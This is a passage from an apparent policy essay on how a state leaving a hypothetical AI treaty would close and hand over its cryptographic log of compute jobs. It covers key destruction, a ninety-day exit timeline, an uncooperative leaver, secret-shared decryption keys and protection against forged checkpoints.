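1. Observers watch a hardware security module generate the key, with a setting that prevents anyone from exporting it in readable form. If the key was ever on an ordinary computer, the later steps prove very little.
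2. The custodian registers every backup. Many modules can copy a key in encrypted form to another module, so observers need to count all the modules and backup cards.
3. At the end, observers compare the module's own count of signatures with the number of published checkpoints.
4. Staff erase and shred the module and every registered backup while the observers watch.

Suppose X's key has signed hourly checkpoints from 1 January 2041 until noon on 22 March 2043. The module should have counted 19,452 signatures. A count of 19,455 would mean someone had made three signatures that X hasn't published. A count of 19,452 would rule out secret signatures by that module only if its counter were accurate, and it would not show whether anyone had signed with a copy of the key elsewhere.

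All this evidence depends on trusting the module's maker. A state could have built a module with a hidden way to extract the key, and observers from rival states would readily believe this if X's own industry had supplied the module. The test-ban organisation's decommissioning report will have the same limit, because it can show that staff followed a procedure but not that no copy of the key survives.

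The other parties should therefore act as if X had kept the key. If they record the final checkpoint in the trust list and reject the key's signature on any larger checkpoint, a hidden copy is of little use against them. X itself benefits most from destroying the key, because a thief could otherwise use it to forge documents in X's name.

### Ninety days with a cooperative leaver

In this example, X gives notice on 1 January 2043, when its log has 12 million records. Several parties already have copies of the log. It hashes each record in encrypted form, so these parties can recompute the root hash without being able to read the records.

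| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 January | X notifies the parties, the inspectorate and the witnesses. The inspectorate saves the latest cosigned checkpoint and alerts the standby custodian. |
| 1–7 | 2–8 January | Three parties recompute the root hash from their copies. X supplies anything missing. |
| 8–30 | 9–31 January | Inspectors open 300 random records with decryption keys held outside X. They also collect the reading software, old trust lists and notices of theft. |
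| 31–60 | 1 February–2 March | X and the other parties list every disputed record and every receipt without a matching record. |
| 61–79 | 3–21 March | The standby custodian generates a key for the new log, and the witnesses accept it. The data centre practises on a test log with a separate key. |
| 80 | 22 March | X adds all pending records and a notice naming the new log. It signs the final checkpoint, at about 12,219,000 records, and the witnesses cosign it. The new log opens with this checkpoint as its first record. |
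| 81 | 23 March | The list keeper publishes the final size and root hash, and ends the validity of X's key for larger checkpoints. |
| 82–85 | 24–27 March | Parties check their complete copies against the final root hash. |
| 86 | 28 March | X destroys its signing modules and backups in front of observers. |
| 90 | 1 April | X leaves with its own copy of the old log and the latest cosigned checkpoint of the new one. |

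The old log closes on day 80 so that the closing steps can take place before X's duties end on day 90. The data centre sends the roughly 27,000 records from the last ten days straight to the new log. It also declares the finished part of any job still running on day 90.

Inspectors use the sample of 300 records to test whether outsiders can read the copies. If 1% of the decryption keys were wrong, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

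Copying should take little time, but the treaty should set a minimum download speed. After DigiCert raised its download limit, the volunteer who saved its logs for late 2025 used parallel connections and finished in about four days, according to the discussion Roos began. X's 12 million records take up 12 gigabytes. Even at one megabit per second, a party could copy them in just over a day, so X couldn't blame a slow connection for a delay of weeks.

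If X changed its mind on day 89, it could stay in the treaty, leave the new custodian in charge, and apply for a new key if it wanted custody back. Destroying the old key on day 86 would have done no harm.

### Ninety days with a leaver who refuses

Now suppose that X obstructs every step.

| What X refuses to do | What the other parties can do | Do they need copies made beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
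| Give notice | Start the procedure when X misses a checkpoint deadline or blocks copying | No |
| Supply missing records | Nothing, because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash | **Yes, copies of the records** |
| Help to open encrypted records | Use decryption keys deposited outside X | **Yes, copies of the keys** |
| Explain receipts without records | Treat each one as an unexplained omission | **Yes, copies of the receipts** |
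| Sign a final checkpoint | Adopt the largest checkpoint that has six cosignatures | No, if a witness or party has kept that checkpoint |
| Name the new log | Install the standby custodian through the trust list | No for the appointment, **yes for the old records** |
| Stop using its key | Tell the witnesses and verifiers to accept nothing larger | No |
| Destroy its key | Assume that a copy exists | No |
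| Declare the last ten days' jobs | Look for other evidence, such as satellite images or informants | Copies can't help, because the records don't exist |

The remaining parties can fix nearly every problem with signatures by agreeing among themselves, but they can't recover the content of a record that never left X.

How much the parties lose depends on how often they copied the log. If X cuts the connection without warning, a party that copies every hour is missing at most about 114 records, while one that copies monthly may be missing more than 80,000. The cosigned checkpoints show how many records there were and stop X from producing an altered version later. But if X never produces the records, the parties will know only that the records existed.

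Seven days of blocked copying, the limit suggested above, would leave about 19,000 records in this position if the witnesses kept cosigning. They might well do so, because ordinary witnesses never receive the records. The treaty could close this gap by requiring at least two of the six cosignatures to come from witnesses that keep a full encrypted copy and sign only after receiving the new records. No checkpoint would then be valid until its records existed outside X. If X withheld the records, it could not produce valid checkpoints and would lose custody within 72 hours.

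These two witnesses would need more storage than the others and would become targets for theft. At least three witnesses should therefore keep copies, so that a fault at one doesn't stop the log.

A hostile departing custodian may also try to confuse the succession by publishing a closing notice that names its own choice of new log. Verifiers should follow the trust list rather than the notice. Otherwise the departing custodian could appoint a successor it controls and continue to manage its old records from outside the treaty.

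### Secrecy after the exit

A departing state will worry about the records that remain with governments that may now be its rivals. A similar problem arose under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory but limits use of the images to the treaty's purposes. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left that November. Russia then asked the remaining members, most of them US allies, for written guarantees that they wouldn't pass images of Russia to the United States. It found their answers inadequate and left in December 2021. Russia may have had other reasons to leave, but the limit on use evidently didn't reassure it.

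An AI treaty would have this problem in both directions, because X would also leave with encrypted copies of other states' logs. Whether a copy can harm the state it describes depends mainly on who can decrypt it.

A method called secret sharing can divide a decryption key into nine shares so that any six recover the key and any five reveal nothing about it. Suppose X may choose three of the nine holders. If six shares are enough, the other six holders can read X's records without its consent. If recovery takes seven shares, X's three holders can block every request, including one about a forbidden job. No threshold avoids both problems, because X's holders can block recovery whenever the other six have too few shares to recover the key themselves.

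A treaty meant to settle old accusations has to let the outsiders read a disputed record. It can limit what they see by giving each record its own decryption key, so that a dispute about one job would let them read only that job's record. If each key share is 32 bytes, each holder would store about 390 megabytes for X's log. The treaty could also require a written request, with a copy sent to X even after X has left.

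The holders might promise to delete their shares after thirty years, but X could not confirm that nobody had kept a copy, just as the others could not confirm this about X's log key. X would be safer keeping unnecessary detail out of the log from the beginning, for example by recording a program's hash instead of its name and purpose.

### Protection against checkpoints forged in the leaver's name

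Once X has left, the remaining witnesses may all belong to governments that distrust it. If six of them colluded and had X's old key, they could sign a checkpoint dated 2040 with an invented record of a forbidden job. No outsider could detect the forgery from the signatures.

X's best defence is its own copy of the log, including every cosigned checkpoint. If the forgers produced a false checkpoint for 2040, X could produce the true one. With a quorum of six out of nine, at least three witnesses would have signed both. X would have evidence against particular agencies, although they could still claim that someone had stolen their keys.

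X should also record the log's final size and root hash somewhere its rivals don't control. It could print them in its official gazette on day 81 and send them to the treaty's depositary with a request to circulate them to every UN member. Anyone who later produced a checkpoint signed with X's key for a larger log, or for a smaller one inconsistent with the final tree, would have to explain the mismatch.

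The treaty can add two rules for X's benefit. X should answer only for records under the final checkpoint and for those its data centre signed and sent to the new log in the last ten days. The new custodian should always sign with its own key and under its own name, so nobody can mistake its later entries for X's.

These protections give even a party leaving on bad terms a reason to cooperate until day 80. If X leaves without signing a final checkpoint, the other parties decide which checkpoint was the last, and X has no agreed end point to cite if someone produces a forgery in 2055.
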